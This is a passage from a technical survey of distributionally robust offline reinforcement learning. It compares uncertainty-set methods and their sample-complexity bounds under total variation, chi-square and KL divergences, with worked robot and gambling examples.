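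A KL radius of 0.01 around a 60% chance of heads includes coins with a chance as low as 53%, and a radius of 0.2 includes coins with a chance as low as 29%. Most of the coins on which the ordinary policy failed therefore lie outside the smaller set, so the guarantee for that set does not explain why the robust policy did better on them. A likely reason is that a gambler does best with a few large bets when the coin is unfavourable and many small ones when it is favourable, and caution about the coin leads the policy to bet more at a time.

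In these tests, every combination had the same number of samples. Shi and Chi also used whole episodes, up to about 700,000 of them, from a gambler who chose stakes at random. DRVI-LCB again did better than DRVI, most clearly when there were few episodes. Random stakes still give every available action a chance to appear, so none of the experiments leaves actions out of the data altogether. The results support using the penalty and the fixed radius, but they do not test the claim about partial coverage.

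## Can one uncertainty set cover both sampling error and changed dynamics?

DRVI-LCB guards against changed dynamics with a fixed uncertainty set and against sampling error with a penalty. DRQI's shrinking sets have much the same effect as a penalty, so a learner could use sets of models for both purposes. *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023) puts a second uncertainty set around every nominal model that fits the data. Wang and colleagues use a single set around the estimated model, whose radius is the sum of the data radius $\kappa$ and the mismatch radius $\sigma$.

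### A set around every plausible model

Suppose the log is consistent with any fall probability between 3% and 8% for a fast step, and a polished floor can add up to 5 percentage points. Double pessimism plans for 13%, the worst change to the worst plausible nominal model. The algorithm that Blanchet and colleagues build on this idea, P2MPO (Doubly Pessimistic Model-based Policy Optimization), works with a log of $n$ independent episodes of $H$ steps each:

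1. From a class of candidate models, pick the one that makes the logged transitions most likely, $\hat P$.
2. Keep every candidate $P$ whose squared distance from $\hat P$, averaged over the logged state-action pairs, is at most a threshold $\xi$. Call this collection $\hat{\mathcal C}$.
3. Around each model $P$ in $\hat{\mathcal C}$, place an uncertainty set $\mathcal U_\sigma(P)$ with mismatch radius $\sigma$.
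4. Return the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\min_{P\in\hat{\mathcal C}}\;\min_{P'\in\,\mathcal U_\sigma(P)}V^\pi_{P'}$$

If $\hat{\mathcal C}$ contains $P_0$, then $J(\pi)$ never exceeds the robust value of $\pi$. As in DRQI's proof, the loss is then at most a sum of one-step errors $e(s,a)$ along the path of the best policy $\pi^\star$. Each error compares the worst-case expectation around $P$ with the one around $P_0$. The log controls the errors only on average over its own distribution $\mu$, so the proof changes distributions with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality:

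$$\mathbb E_{d}\,|e| = \mathbb E_{\mu}\Big[\frac{d}{\mu}\,|e|\Big]\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_\mu\Big[\Big(\frac{d}{\mu}\Big)^2\Big]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_\mu[e^2]}$$

The robust partial coverage coefficient, written $C_{\mathrm{avg}}$ here, is the largest value of $\mathbb E_\mu[(d/\mu)^2]$ over all steps and all models in $\mathcal U_\sigma(P_0)$. Because the expectation averages over state-action pairs, a rare gap in the data has little effect on it. If $\pi^\star$ spends 1% of its time on a pair that makes up 0.01% of the log, the largest ratio is 100, but $C_{\mathrm{avg}}$ can be as low as 2.

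$C_{\mathrm{avg}}$ can exceed the square of Shi and Chi's clipped coefficient. In a longer version of the paper, Blanchet and colleagues state that it can't, but they overlook the clipping. Suppose $\pi^\star$ and the logged data both stay in the same one of 16 states, and four actions appear equally often in the log. Then $C_{\mathrm{avg}}$ is 4, while the clipped coefficient is $(1/16)/(1/4)=1/4$ and its square is 1/16.

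Robust partial coverage also requires more than its name suggests when the sets use total variation. With a positive radius, such a set lets any action lead to any state with a small probability. The best policy can then reach any state, so the log must contain its action in every state. If the nominal environment never reaches some state, no log can satisfy this condition. The same holds for the single-set method, which relies on Shi and Chi's coefficient.

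For total variation sets and a finite number of states, P2MPO needs on the order of $C_{\mathrm{avg}}H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. For KL sets, this number is multiplied by $e^{2H/\lambda_0}/\sigma^2$, where $\lambda_0$ is an assumed lower bound on the dual variable $\lambda$. With $H=10$ and $\lambda_0=1$, the exponential alone is about 485 million. Blanchet and colleagues note that Shi and Chi's techniques would remove the exponential in the tabular case, but would introduce factors that depend on the rarest recorded state-action pair and the rarest transition.

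P2MPO's main attraction is that it applies to any class of models that contains $P_0$. The factor $S^2A$ measures the size of the class of all possible models, and a smaller class needs less data. With 16 states and 4 actions, $S^2A$ is 1,024. If the learner knows that $P_0$ is one of 1,000 candidates, the logarithm of 1,000, about 7, replaces that factor. Blanchet and colleagues also treat factored problems, where the state has several components and each depends on only a few others. With ten yes-or-no components that each depend on two components, there are 1,024 states, and the factor falls from about a million times $A$ to 800 times $A$.

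The algorithm's difficult step is the last, which sets the policy to the maximiser of $J$. Blanchet and colleagues give no method for finding this maximiser, so their guarantee covers the amount of data needed but not the computing time. An approximate maximiser would be good enough, since a policy whose $J$ is within $\eta$ of the maximum loses at most $\eta$ more. Because the threshold $\xi$ is a shared error budget, as in Uehara and Sun's method, $\hat{\mathcal C}$ is non-rectangular, and Wang and colleagues say this makes the problem NP-hard. They cite a general result of Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem but don't prove hardness for this particular set, so the claim is plausible but not established.

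### One larger set

The two layers merge into one if every state-action pair has its own set of plausible distributions and total variation measures the distances. Take any distribution at distance $\sigma+\kappa$ from the estimate $\hat P_{s,a}$. On the straight line between them lies a distribution at distance $\kappa$ from the estimate and $\sigma$ from the far end. The far end therefore belongs to the double set. By the triangle inequality, the double set contains nothing farther away than $\sigma+\kappa$. The worst case over both layers is then the worst case over a single set:

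$$\tilde{\mathcal P}_{s,a}=\big\{p:\;D(p,\hat P_{s,a})\le\sigma+\kappa(s,a)\big\}$$

This is the set that Wang and colleagues use. It is rectangular, so robust value iteration solves the problem:

1. For each recorded pair, estimate the reward and the next-state distribution by averages. Give an unrecorded pair a reward of zero and allow it every next-state distribution.
2. Set the radius of each recorded pair to $\sigma+\kappa(s,a)$, where $\kappa(s,a)$ shrinks as the count $N(s,a)$ grows.
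3. Run robust value iteration until the values settle.
4. In each state pick the action with the highest value. If recorded and unrecorded actions tie, pick a recorded one.

An unrecorded action receives zero reward, and its worst outcome is no better than staying in the same state, so it can at best tie with a recorded action, as in Wang, Xiong and Zou's method. The tie-breaking rule therefore restricts the policy to recorded actions in every state that has them. DRQI, by contrast, can choose an unrecorded action.

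### How much to add for sampling error

A safe choice of $\kappa$ makes the constructed set contain the whole set of radius $\sigma$ around $P_0$. For total variation it is enough that $P_0$ lies within $\kappa$ of the estimate, and Wang and colleagues use

$$\kappa(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{S\log(SA/\delta)}{2N(s,a)}}$$

With 16 states, 4 actions, $\delta=0.05$ and 1,000 visits, this is about 0.24. That is wider than necessary, because DRQI's formula gives 0.13 for the same state-action pair and the smaller set still contains the true model with the required probability. The resulting theorem requires on the order of $S^2C^\star_{\mathrm{rob}}/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ records, where $C^\star_{\mathrm{rob}}$ is Shi and Chi's coefficient. The argument works for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, including the Wasserstein distance.

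A set this large can make the learner choose a policy with lower robust value. Suppose $\sigma=0.05$, the log has 10,000 slow steps without a fall, and 5% of its fast steps end in a fall. The worst-case fall probabilities are then 5% for slow steps and 10% for fast ones, and the fast pace has the higher robust value, 5.26 against 4.14. With the radius above, the learner picks the slow pace until the log has about 515 fast steps, and its policy's robust value is 1.13 lower until then.

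Wang and colleagues therefore propose a much smaller radius, $\kappa(s,a)=\log(SA/\delta)/N(s,a)$. This radius is about 0.007 for the pair with 1,000 visits, and with it the robot would switch to the fast pace after 76 fast steps. The resulting set usually no longer contains the target set. As with Wang, Xiong and Zou's smaller chi-square set, only the error in the learned policy's value matters. Wang and colleagues say they choose $\kappa$ so that the loss of value from the larger set cancels the estimation error.

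For total variation, though, the two don't cancel. At 1,000 visits, the extra radius lowers an expected value by at most 0.007 of the spread of next-state values, while Hoeffding's bound on the sampling error is about 0.06 of the spread. The gap widens with more data, because $\kappa$ falls with $1/N(s,a)$ and the error with $1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$. In the proof $\kappa$ appears only as an additional error, and the argument would work equally well with $\kappa=0$ for every recorded pair. The guarantee comes from having enough data on all of them:

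$$N\;\gtrsim\;\frac{SC^\star_{\mathrm{rob}}+1/\mu_{\min}}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is the share of the rarest recorded pair.

This is Theorem 2 of the paper, and it adds $SC^\star_{\mathrm{rob}}$ and $1/\mu_{\min}$. The remark summarising the theorem and the paper's comparison with earlier work multiply them instead. The product is a valid upper bound because both numbers are at least 1, but it can be much looser. For data spread evenly over 64 pairs, they can both be 64. The sum is then 128 and the product is 4,096, so the product overstates the requirement by a factor of 32.

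The sum can be simplified further. The numerator of $C^\star_{\mathrm{rob}}$ is at most $1/S$ and its denominator is at least $\mu_{\min}$, so $SC^\star_{\mathrm{rob}}$ is at most $1/\mu_{\min}$. Up to a factor of 2, Theorem 2 therefore requires $1/(\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ records, however well the log covers the best policy. If the rarest pair makes up one record in 10,000, the theorem requires 10 million records at $\varepsilon=1$ and an effective horizon of 10, even if the best policy never uses that pair. With a coefficient of 2 and 16 states, the theorem for the larger radius requires about 5 million.

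### When distances do not add up

Chi-square and KL divergence don't satisfy the triangle inequality, so adding the radii for sampling error and changed dynamics may not give a safe radius for these sets. Suppose falls occur on 5% of fast steps in the log, the true rate is 10%, and the rate after deployment is 20%.

| Measure | Nominal from estimate | Deployment from nominal | Sum | Deployment from estimate |
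|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| KL | 0.021 | 0.044 | 0.065 | 0.140 |
| Chi-square | 0.053 | 0.111 | 0.164 | 0.474 |

Under chi-square divergence, a set whose radius is the sum of the two distances is far too small to contain the deployment environment. Wang and colleagues therefore control only the difference in values for these sets, where $\kappa$ does offset the sampling error.

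A chi-square set of radius $\sigma$ lowers an expectation by about $\sqrt{\sigma\,\mathrm{Var}(V)}$, and the main part of the sampling error is at most $c\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(V)/N(s,a)}$ for some $c$. The extra radius covers the error if

$$\sqrt{\sigma+\kappa}\;\ge\;\sqrt\sigma+\frac{c}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \kappa=2c\sqrt{\frac{\sigma}{N(s,a)}}+\frac{c^2}{N(s,a)}$$

(The paper's formula leaves $c$ unsquared.) Without mismatch this is $c^2/N(s,a)$, the form that Wang, Xiong and Zou used for ordinary offline learning. With mismatch the radius has to grow more, because the square root rises more slowly at larger values. For $c=1$ and 1,000 visits, $\kappa$ is 0.001 when $\sigma=0$ and 0.021 when $\sigma=0.1$.

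The chi-square theorem requires $SC^\star_{\mathrm{rob}}/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ records plus a burn-in of $S/(C^\star_{\mathrm{rob}}\mu_{\min}^2)$. Wang and colleagues describe it as the first such result for chi-square sets. The burn-in is larger than the proof requires. It is the dataset size at which a secondary error, of order $S/((1-\gamma)^2\mu_{\min}N)$, drops below the main one, but bringing the secondary error below $\varepsilon$ takes only $S/((1-\gamma)^2\mu_{\min}\varepsilon)$ records. With 16 states, $C^\star_{\mathrm{rob}}=2$, an effective horizon of 10, $\varepsilon=1$, and the rarest state-action pair making up one record in 10,000, the secondary error requires 16 million records, whereas the stated burn-in is 800 million.

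For KL sets the cancellation is neater. The dual formula subtracts $\lambda\sigma$, and the sampling error is at most $\lambda$ times the relative error of an average. If $\kappa$ is at least as large as the relative error, the extra $\lambda\kappa$ covers it at every $\lambda$. Wang and colleagues use the relative-error bound from Shi and Chi's penalty:

$$\kappa(s,a)=c\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{\hat P_{\min}N(s,a)}\log\frac{2(1+\sigma)N^3S}{(1-\gamma)\delta}}$$

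where $\hat P_{\min}$ is the smallest positive observed frequency. Their printed proof inserts the largest possible $\lambda$ at a point where only the actual one is justified, but comparing the two dual formulas at the same $\lambda$ repairs it.

DRVI-LCB multiplies this relative error by the largest possible $\lambda$, while the single set multiplies it by the actual $\lambda$, and the difference can be large in practice. Suppose the robot has 5,000 steps of data at each pace, with 5% of the fast ones ending in a fall, a KL radius of 0.0207, $\delta=0.05$ and $c=1$. DRVI-LCB's penalty reaches its cap, so it values both paces at zero. With the single set, the worst case is a fall on about 33% of fast steps, which gives the fast pace a value of 2.5. The slow pace keeps a value of 6, because a KL set of any size around "never falls" contains no other distribution. The learner therefore correctly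 picks the slow pace.

But the same property makes the single set dangerous when there is little data. If a log of 20 fast steps contains no falls, the learner values the fast pace at 10, whatever $\kappa$ is. The theorem avoids this case by requiring at least $8\log(1/\delta)/(\mu_{\min}P_{\min})$ records, about 960 if half of the log is fast steps. Chi-square sets have the same problem. The double set avoids it if the candidate class includes models with falls, because some of those models remain plausible after 20 safe steps.

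### Rates and computing costs

| Method | Set | Data needed, up to constants and logs | Burn-in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double set | total variation | $C_{\mathrm{avg}}S^2AH^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes | none |
| Double set | KL | $C_{\mathrm{avg}}S^2AH^4e^{2H/\lambda_0}/(\sigma^2\varepsilon^2)$ episodes | none |
| Single set, large $\kappa$ | total variation | $S^2C^\star_{\mathrm{rob}}/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ records | none |
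| Single set, small $\kappa$ | total variation | $(SC^\star_{\mathrm{rob}}+1/\mu_{\min})/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ records | $1/((1-\gamma)^2\mu_{\min})$ |
| Single set | chi-square | $SC^\star_{\mathrm{rob}}/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ records | $S/(C^\star_{\mathrm{rob}}\mu_{\min}^2)$ |
| Single set | KL | $SC^\star_{\mathrm{rob}}/(P_{\min}(1-\gamma)^4\sigma^2\varepsilon^2)$ records | $1/(\mu_{\min}P_{\min})$ |

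The burn-in cost for the small total variation radius and the factor $1/\sigma^2$ for KL sets appear only in the proof by Wang and colleagues, so these two entries differ from the theorems in their main text. With that factor, the KL rate has the same form as DRVI-LCB's, except that $P_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability anywhere in the nominal model, while DRVI-LCB's bound takes the minimum only over transitions that the best policy can cause.

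Wang and colleagues list the double set's total variation rate without the factor $A$, so they say that the single set with their large radius matches it. Under the rate that Blanchet and colleagues derive, the single set saves a factor of $A$. This comparison is rough because the coverage coefficients differ, and because the double-set theorem counts whole episodes and allows different transition probabilities at every step.

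The single set clearly takes less computing time than the double one, for which no efficient exact method is known. Each pass of robust value iteration takes on the order of $S^2A\log S$ operations for total variation and chi-square sets, and $S^2A$ up to logarithms for KL sets. Wang and colleagues argue that their method also needs significantly less computation than DRVI-LCB, whose updates involve a penalty and an extra maximum. In their timings with KL sets, it was faster on all three test problems. But a program can compute the penalty once, and then each pass needs only a subtraction and a comparison per state-action pair, or about $SA$ operations. The saving should therefore be a modest constant factor.

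### FrozenLake and a shorter gambling game

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on the 4-by-4 FrozenLake grid and on a gambling game with a 60% chance of heads that ends at a balance of 0 or 20. The data distribution put half its weight on the best robust action and half on a random one. They set $\sigma$ to 0.1 and averaged the results over ten runs.

With total variation sets, the small $\kappa$ gave a lower suboptimality gap and faster convergence than both the large $\kappa$ and a version of DRVI-LCB adapted to total variation. With chi-square and KL sets, the single-set method and DRVI-LCB converged at similar speeds, and non-robust dynamic programming was much slower. The ranking was the same in the gambling game at $\sigma=0.2$.

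The total variation result is good evidence that the large radius is too cautious in practice. It is weaker evidence about whether a small positive $\kappa$ is useful, because Wang and colleagues did not report a run with $\kappa=0$ on recorded pairs. They also adapted the chi-square and total variation penalties themselves, so the comparison with DRVI-LCB depends partly on how well they tuned those penalties. A total variation set with a radius of 0.1 also includes odd worst cases, such as a 10% chance that a bet of one coin costs the gambler the entire balance. The tests measured how quickly the gap closes with more data, not how the policies perform with a different coin.

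The single-set method must also store an estimated next-state distribution for every state-action pair, which limits it to small problems. In *Model-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Robustness*, Zhang, Farhat and colleagues (2025) have since proposed a form of double pessimism that does not estimate a transition model. They aim for a method that is robust to model mismatch and scales to large environments.

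## Does robustness cost more data than ordinary reinforcement learning?

Robust offline methods need data both to cover the right states and actions and to guard against changed dynamics. The coverage problem disappears with a generative model, which is a simulator of the nominal environment that returns as many next states as the learner requests for any state-action pair. The learner draws the same number of next states for every pair and runs DRVI, which guards against changed dynamics with an uncertainty set of radius $\sigma$ and relies on the number of samples alone to limit sampling error.

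With such a simulator, ordinary reinforcement learning needs on the order of $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples, and no method can do better except by logarithmic factors. For several years nobody knew whether the minimax objective of robust learning requires more samples, because every upper bound for robust learning was above the ordinary rate and every lower bound was below it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the answer depends on the uncertainty set. Robust learning never needs more data than ordinary learning with total variation sets, but it can need much more with chi-square sets.

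### Total variation and chi-square rates

For total variation sets, the upper and lower bounds match at

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\max\{1-\gamma,\,\sigma\}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

up to constants and logarithms. The upper bound holds for every radius between 0 and 1, and the lower bound for every radius that is not too close to 1. Up to a radius of $1-\gamma$ this is the ordinary rate. Beyond that, robust learning needs fewer samples by a factor of $\sigma/(1-\gamma)$. The upper bound applies only to fairly accurate policies. At an effective horizon of 100 and a radius of 0.1, $\varepsilon$ can be at most about 3.2, when values go up to 100.

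For chi-square sets, the 2024 revision of the paper gives an upper bound of $SA(1+\sigma)/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ for every positive radius. Its lower bound matches this at a radius of about 1, so robust learning there needs about $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as many samples as ordinary learning. At larger radii, the lower bound falls below the ordinary rate and exceeds it again only when the radius is above about $1/(1-\gamma)^3$.

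The dip came from the proof. Wang, Bastian and colleagues credit Shi and colleagues with sharper bounds, which multiply the ordinary rate by

$$1+\frac{\sigma}{1-\gamma}\;\;\text{(lower)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1+\frac{\max\{\sigma,\sqrt\sigma\}}{1-\gamma}\;\;\text{(upper)}$$

These agree for radii below $(1-\gamma)^2$ and above 1, and in between they differ by at most a factor of about $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. A chi-square set therefore never reduces the amount of data needed.

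At an effective horizon of 100 and a radius of 0.1, the ordinary rate is $10^6\,SA/\varepsilon^2$. The total variation rate is a tenth of that, and the chi-square rate is between 11 and 33 times the ordinary rate. According to the *Operations Research* abstract, the robust data requirement is "always smaller" than the ordinary one for total variation and "far exceeds" it for chi-square. Both phrases overstate the difference at small radii, where all three rates are the same up to constants and logarithms.

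### Why the shape of the set matters

A total variation set lowers the data requirement because it narrows the spread of robust values. Let $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest robust values of a policy. From any state, one distribution in the set takes a share $\sigma$ of every nominal probability and gives it to the lowest-valued state. The worst case is at least as bad as this, so

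$$V_{\max}\;\le\;1+\gamma\big[(1-\sigma)V_{\max}+\sigma V_{\min}\big]$$

Subtracting $V_{\min}$ from both sides and rearranging gives

$$V_{\max}-V_{\min}\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma+\gamma\sigma}$$

At an effective horizon of 100 and a radius of $\sigma = 0.1$, robust values differ between states by at most 9.2, while ordinary values can differ by up to 100. Being in a good state is less of an advantage in the robust problem because the adversary can send the learner to the worst state within about $1/\sigma$ steps.

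The spread determines how much sampling error accumulates. With $n$ samples per pair, each step contributes an error proportional to the standard deviation of the next-state value divided by $\sqrt n$. Shi and colleagues bound the sum of these standard deviations along a path by the order of $\sqrt{\text{spread}}/(1-\gamma)$. Setting the total error equal to $\varepsilon$ gives

$$n\;\approx\;\frac{\text{spread}}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}$$

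A spread of $1/(1-\gamma)$ gives the ordinary rate, and a spread of $1/\sigma$ gives the total variation rate for large radii. The minimisation itself adds no sampling error. In the total variation dual, the term multiplied by $\sigma$ depends only on the cap $\alpha$ and the lowest value over all states, not on the estimated probabilities.

The lower bound comes from a choice between two actions that reach a rewarding state with probabilities $p$ and $p-\Delta$. The choice matters only if $p$ exceeds $\sigma$, since otherwise the adversary can block the transition. Shi and colleagues set $p$ slightly above $\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}$. A loss of $\varepsilon$ then corresponds to a $\Delta$ proportional to $(1-\gamma)\max\{1-\gamma,\sigma\}\,\varepsilon$, and telling the actions apart takes about $p/\Delta^2$ samples. Raising $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 0.1 at an effective horizon of 100 makes both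 $p$ and $\Delta$ ten times as large, so the learner needs a tenth as many samples.

Chi-square sets treat rare transitions differently. If a fall has nominal probability $q$, a set of radius $\sigma$ lets that probability rise to $q+\sqrt{\sigma q(1-q)}$. The square root is steep near zero, so when $q$ is small, a small error in estimating it becomes a much larger error in the worst-case probability.

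Suppose the warehouse robot has a discount factor of 0.99 and falls on one in 10,000 fast steps, but the estimate from the samples is two in 10,000. Always moving fast is worth $1/(1-\gamma+\gamma f)$, where $f$ is the fall probability in the model used for planning. The table shows how much error the doubled estimate causes in that value.

| Set, radius 0.1 | Worst-case $f$, true nominal model | Worst-case $f$, doubled estimate | Error in the value of the fast pace |
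|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary learning) | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.96 |
| Total variation | 0.1001 | 0.1002 | 0.008 |
| Chi-square | 0.0033 | 0.0047 | 7.2 |
| KL | 0.0226 | 0.0258 | 2.8 |

A rough calculation connects this to the chi-square rate. After $n$ visits, the estimate of $q$ is off by about $\sqrt{q/n}$, and the worst-case fall probability is off by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{n}}+\frac12\sqrt{\frac{\sigma}{n}}$$

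As falls become rarer, the ordinary error $\sqrt{q/n}$ goes to zero, but the other term does not. A fall can reduce the return by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the error can recur over $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so the remaining term can add up to about $\sqrt{\sigma/n}/(2(1-\gamma)^2)$. Keeping this below $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\sigma/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ samples per pair, which is how much the sharper lower bound exceeds the ordinary rate.

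The size of the set does not explain the difference. Every distribution within a chi-square radius of 0.1 is also within a total variation radius of 0.16, so a learner using the total variation set can guard against more models with less data. But a learner that needs a policy for the chi-square set can't avoid collecting the extra data by swapping sets, because a policy that is nearly optimal for the larger set may be far from optimal for the smaller one.

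### KL sets

KL sets also magnify rare transitions, and the earlier bounds, including Shi and Chi's, had $\sigma^2$ in the denominator or a factor of $1/P_{\min}$ at every radius, where $P_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. Wang, Bastian and colleagues' upper bound removes both defects. They assume known rewards between 0 and 1, a separate KL set for each state-action pair, and equally many independent simulator samples for every pair. For radii up to 1, robust value iteration then needs on the order of

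$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\left(\min\Big\{e^{2\sigma/P_{\min}},\;1+\frac{2\sqrt\sigma}{P_{\min}},\;\frac{2}{P_{\min}}\Big\}+\frac{\sqrt\sigma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

samples. As $\sigma$ goes to zero, the bracket goes to 1 and leaves the ordinary rate. For radii between 1 and $\log(1/P_{\min})$, the bracket becomes $1/P_{\min}+e^\sigma/(1-\gamma)$.

With a radius of 0.1, an effective horizon of 100 and $P_{\min}=0.05$, the bracket is about 45. For the same values, the best earlier bound that Wang, Bastian and colleagues list, $SA/(P_{\min}(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$, is 2,000 times the ordinary rate.

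Some extra cost is unavoidable. For radii between $1-\gamma$ and $\log(1/P_{\min})$, Wang, Bastian and colleagues prove that any method needs at least the ordinary rate times

$$\max\Big\{1,\;\frac{\sigma e^\sigma}{1-\gamma},\;\frac{\sigma^2(1-\gamma)}{P_{\min}}\Big\}$$

where the last term requires $P_{\min}\le 1/8$. In the same example this factor is 11. The proof covers only very accurate policies, with $\varepsilon$ below about 0.02 out of a possible 100.

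The dependence on $P_{\min}$ is less settled. If the rarest transition has probability 0.0001 instead of 0.05, the upper bound rises to about 6,400 times the ordinary rate, while the lower bound stays at 11 times. According to the paper's introduction, the largest gap between the bounds is on the order of $\max\{1/(1-\gamma),\,(1-\gamma)/P_{\min}\}$, which is 100 here. At a radius of 0.01, however, the bounds in the two theorems differ by a factor of about 2,000, and the gap in the paper's table for this case is also well above 100.

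At a radius of $\log(1/P_{\min})$ or more, the number of samples required falls to about $SA/P_{\min}$, regardless of $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$. The uncertainty set then includes a model in which the worst possible next state occurs with certainty, so the learner only has to see each possible next state once. With $P_{\min}=0.05$, the threshold is a radius of about 3, and the learner needs about 20 samples per state-action pair, times a logarithmic factor. Just below that radius, the exact probabilities still matter, and very accurate policies still need many samples.

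### Q-learning and average rewards

Q-learning needs no transition model. It stores only the Q-function and adjusts it with each new batch of samples. Unlike ordinary Q-learning, robust Q-learning must estimate a worst-case expectation that is nonlinear in the next-state distribution, so estimates from a small batch are biased.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning*, removed the bias for KL sets by randomising the batch size and reweighting the result. An earlier algorithm had used the same idea, but its expected batch size was infinite. Their bound, the first for robust Q-learning, is of order $SA/((1-\gamma)^5P_{\min}^6\sigma^4\varepsilon^2)$. With $P_{\min}=0.05$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the factor $1/(P_{\min}^6\sigma^4)$ alone is $6.4\times10^{11}$.

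The same authors later accepted some bias and controlled it in *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Distributionally Robust Q-Learning* (2023), reaching $SA/((1-\gamma)^4P_{\min}^3\varepsilon^2)$, assuming the radius is small enough. This was the first KL bound that stays finite as $\sigma$ goes to zero, although it does not fall to the ordinary rate there. Part of the remaining gap may have little to do with robustness, because standard Q-learning falls short of the best rate even in ordinary problems. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) call it an open question whether any method that avoids storing a model can be optimal in every regime without losing its memory advantage.

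Some tasks have no natural discount factor, and the objective is the average reward per step over an unlimited future. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and Si, 2025) gave the first guarantee for the robust version of this objective. For KL sets and a family that includes chi-square sets, $SA\,t_{\mathrm{mix}}^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples suffice, where the mixing time $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$ is roughly the number of steps until the starting state stops mattering. The ordinary rate is linear in $t_{\mathrm{mix}}$. The robust result requires a small radius and a nominal environment in which the effect of the starting state fades under every policy.

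For total variation sets, Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, proved matching upper and lower bounds. The rate depends on two spans, $H_0$ for the nominal problem and $H_\sigma$ for the robust one, which measure how much the starting state changes the total reward under the best policy. When $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $\sigma H_0$, the requirement is

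$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\min\{H_0,H_\sigma\}+\sigma H_\sigma^2\Big)$$

while the ordinary rate is $SAH_0/\varepsilon^2$. At a radius of 0.1, spans of $H_0=100$ and $H_\sigma=10$ make robust learning five times cheaper than ordinary learning, and spans of $H_0=2$ and $H_\sigma=10$ make it six times dearer. Yang and colleagues show that the robust span can be larger or smaller than the nominal one. The claim that total variation robustness never costs extra therefore holds for the worst problem with a given discount factor, and it can fail once problems are compared by their spans.

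### From the simulator to a fixed dataset

Shi and colleagues extend their upper bounds to a log of independent records that contains every state-action pair. As in earlier results for such logs, $1/\mu_{\min}$ replaces the number of pairs $SA$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the share of the rarest pair. For total variation sets with a radius $\sigma$ above $1-\gamma$, the new bound is better by a factor of about $\sigma/(1-\gamma)$ than the bound for the single set with a small data radius. The latter bound still grows with the cube of the effective horizon.

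Chi-square sets need extra data in offline learning as well as with a simulator, and so do KL sets, because the simulator lower bounds apply to any balanced log.

The reduction in data from total variation sets does not carry over to partial coverage in the same way, because the log must contain the best policy's action in every state. In a problem with 16 states, a radius of 0.1 is enough for every state to reach the cap of $1/S$ in Shi and Chi's coefficient, so $SC^\star_{\mathrm{rob}}$ equals one over the share of the rarest pair that the best policy uses in any state. If that pair makes up one record in 10,000, the factor is 10,000, even if the best policy would almost never reach that state in the nominal environment. Ordinary offline learning would hardly need those records, so the coverage requirement can increase the data needed by far more than the narrower spread of values reduces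 it.

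## How does the method work when there are too many states to count?

The tabular data requirements all grow with the number of states. A robot with ten sensors, each with ten possible readings, has ten billion states, so most of the states it meets after deployment never appear in its log. The robot can then learn only if records from one state carry information about others. The best-studied assumption that allows this is that transitions and rewards are linear in known features.

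### Linear decision processes

In a linear MDP, a known function gives every state-action pair a vector $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ numbers, its features. There are also $d$ unknown factor distributions $\nu_1,\dots,\nu_d$ over next states and an unknown vector $\theta$ such that

$$P(s'|s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\,\nu_i(s'),\qquad r(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\,\theta_i$$

The robust versions also require non-negative features that sum to one, so the next-state distribution for every state-action pair is a weighted mixture of the same $d$ distributions. For a delivery robot, one of these distributions might describe a step on dry concrete and another a step on wet tile, and the features would give the share of each surface on a stretch of floor. The learner has to know these shares, but not how the robot moves on either surface.

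The expected value of the next state is then a mixture too. If $w_i$ is the expectation of $V$ under $\nu_i$, then

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^d\phi_i(s,a)\,(\theta_i+\gamma w_i)$$

so $d$ numbers determine $Q$ for every pair, including pairs that the log never shows.

A tabular problem is the special case with $d=SA$, in which each state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. Each factor is then the next-state distribution of a single pair, and no two pairs share a factor. The linear assumption reduces the amount of data needed only if $d$ is much smaller than $SA$.

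### Why a separate set for each pair breaks linearity

Suppose there are three possible next states, worth 10, 5 and 0. The first factor reaches them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so its expected value is 8. The second factor always leads to the state worth 5. With a total variation set of radius 0.1 around each state-action pair's next-state distribution, the worst-case expected value is 7 for a pair that uses only the first factor and 4.5 for a pair that uses only the second.

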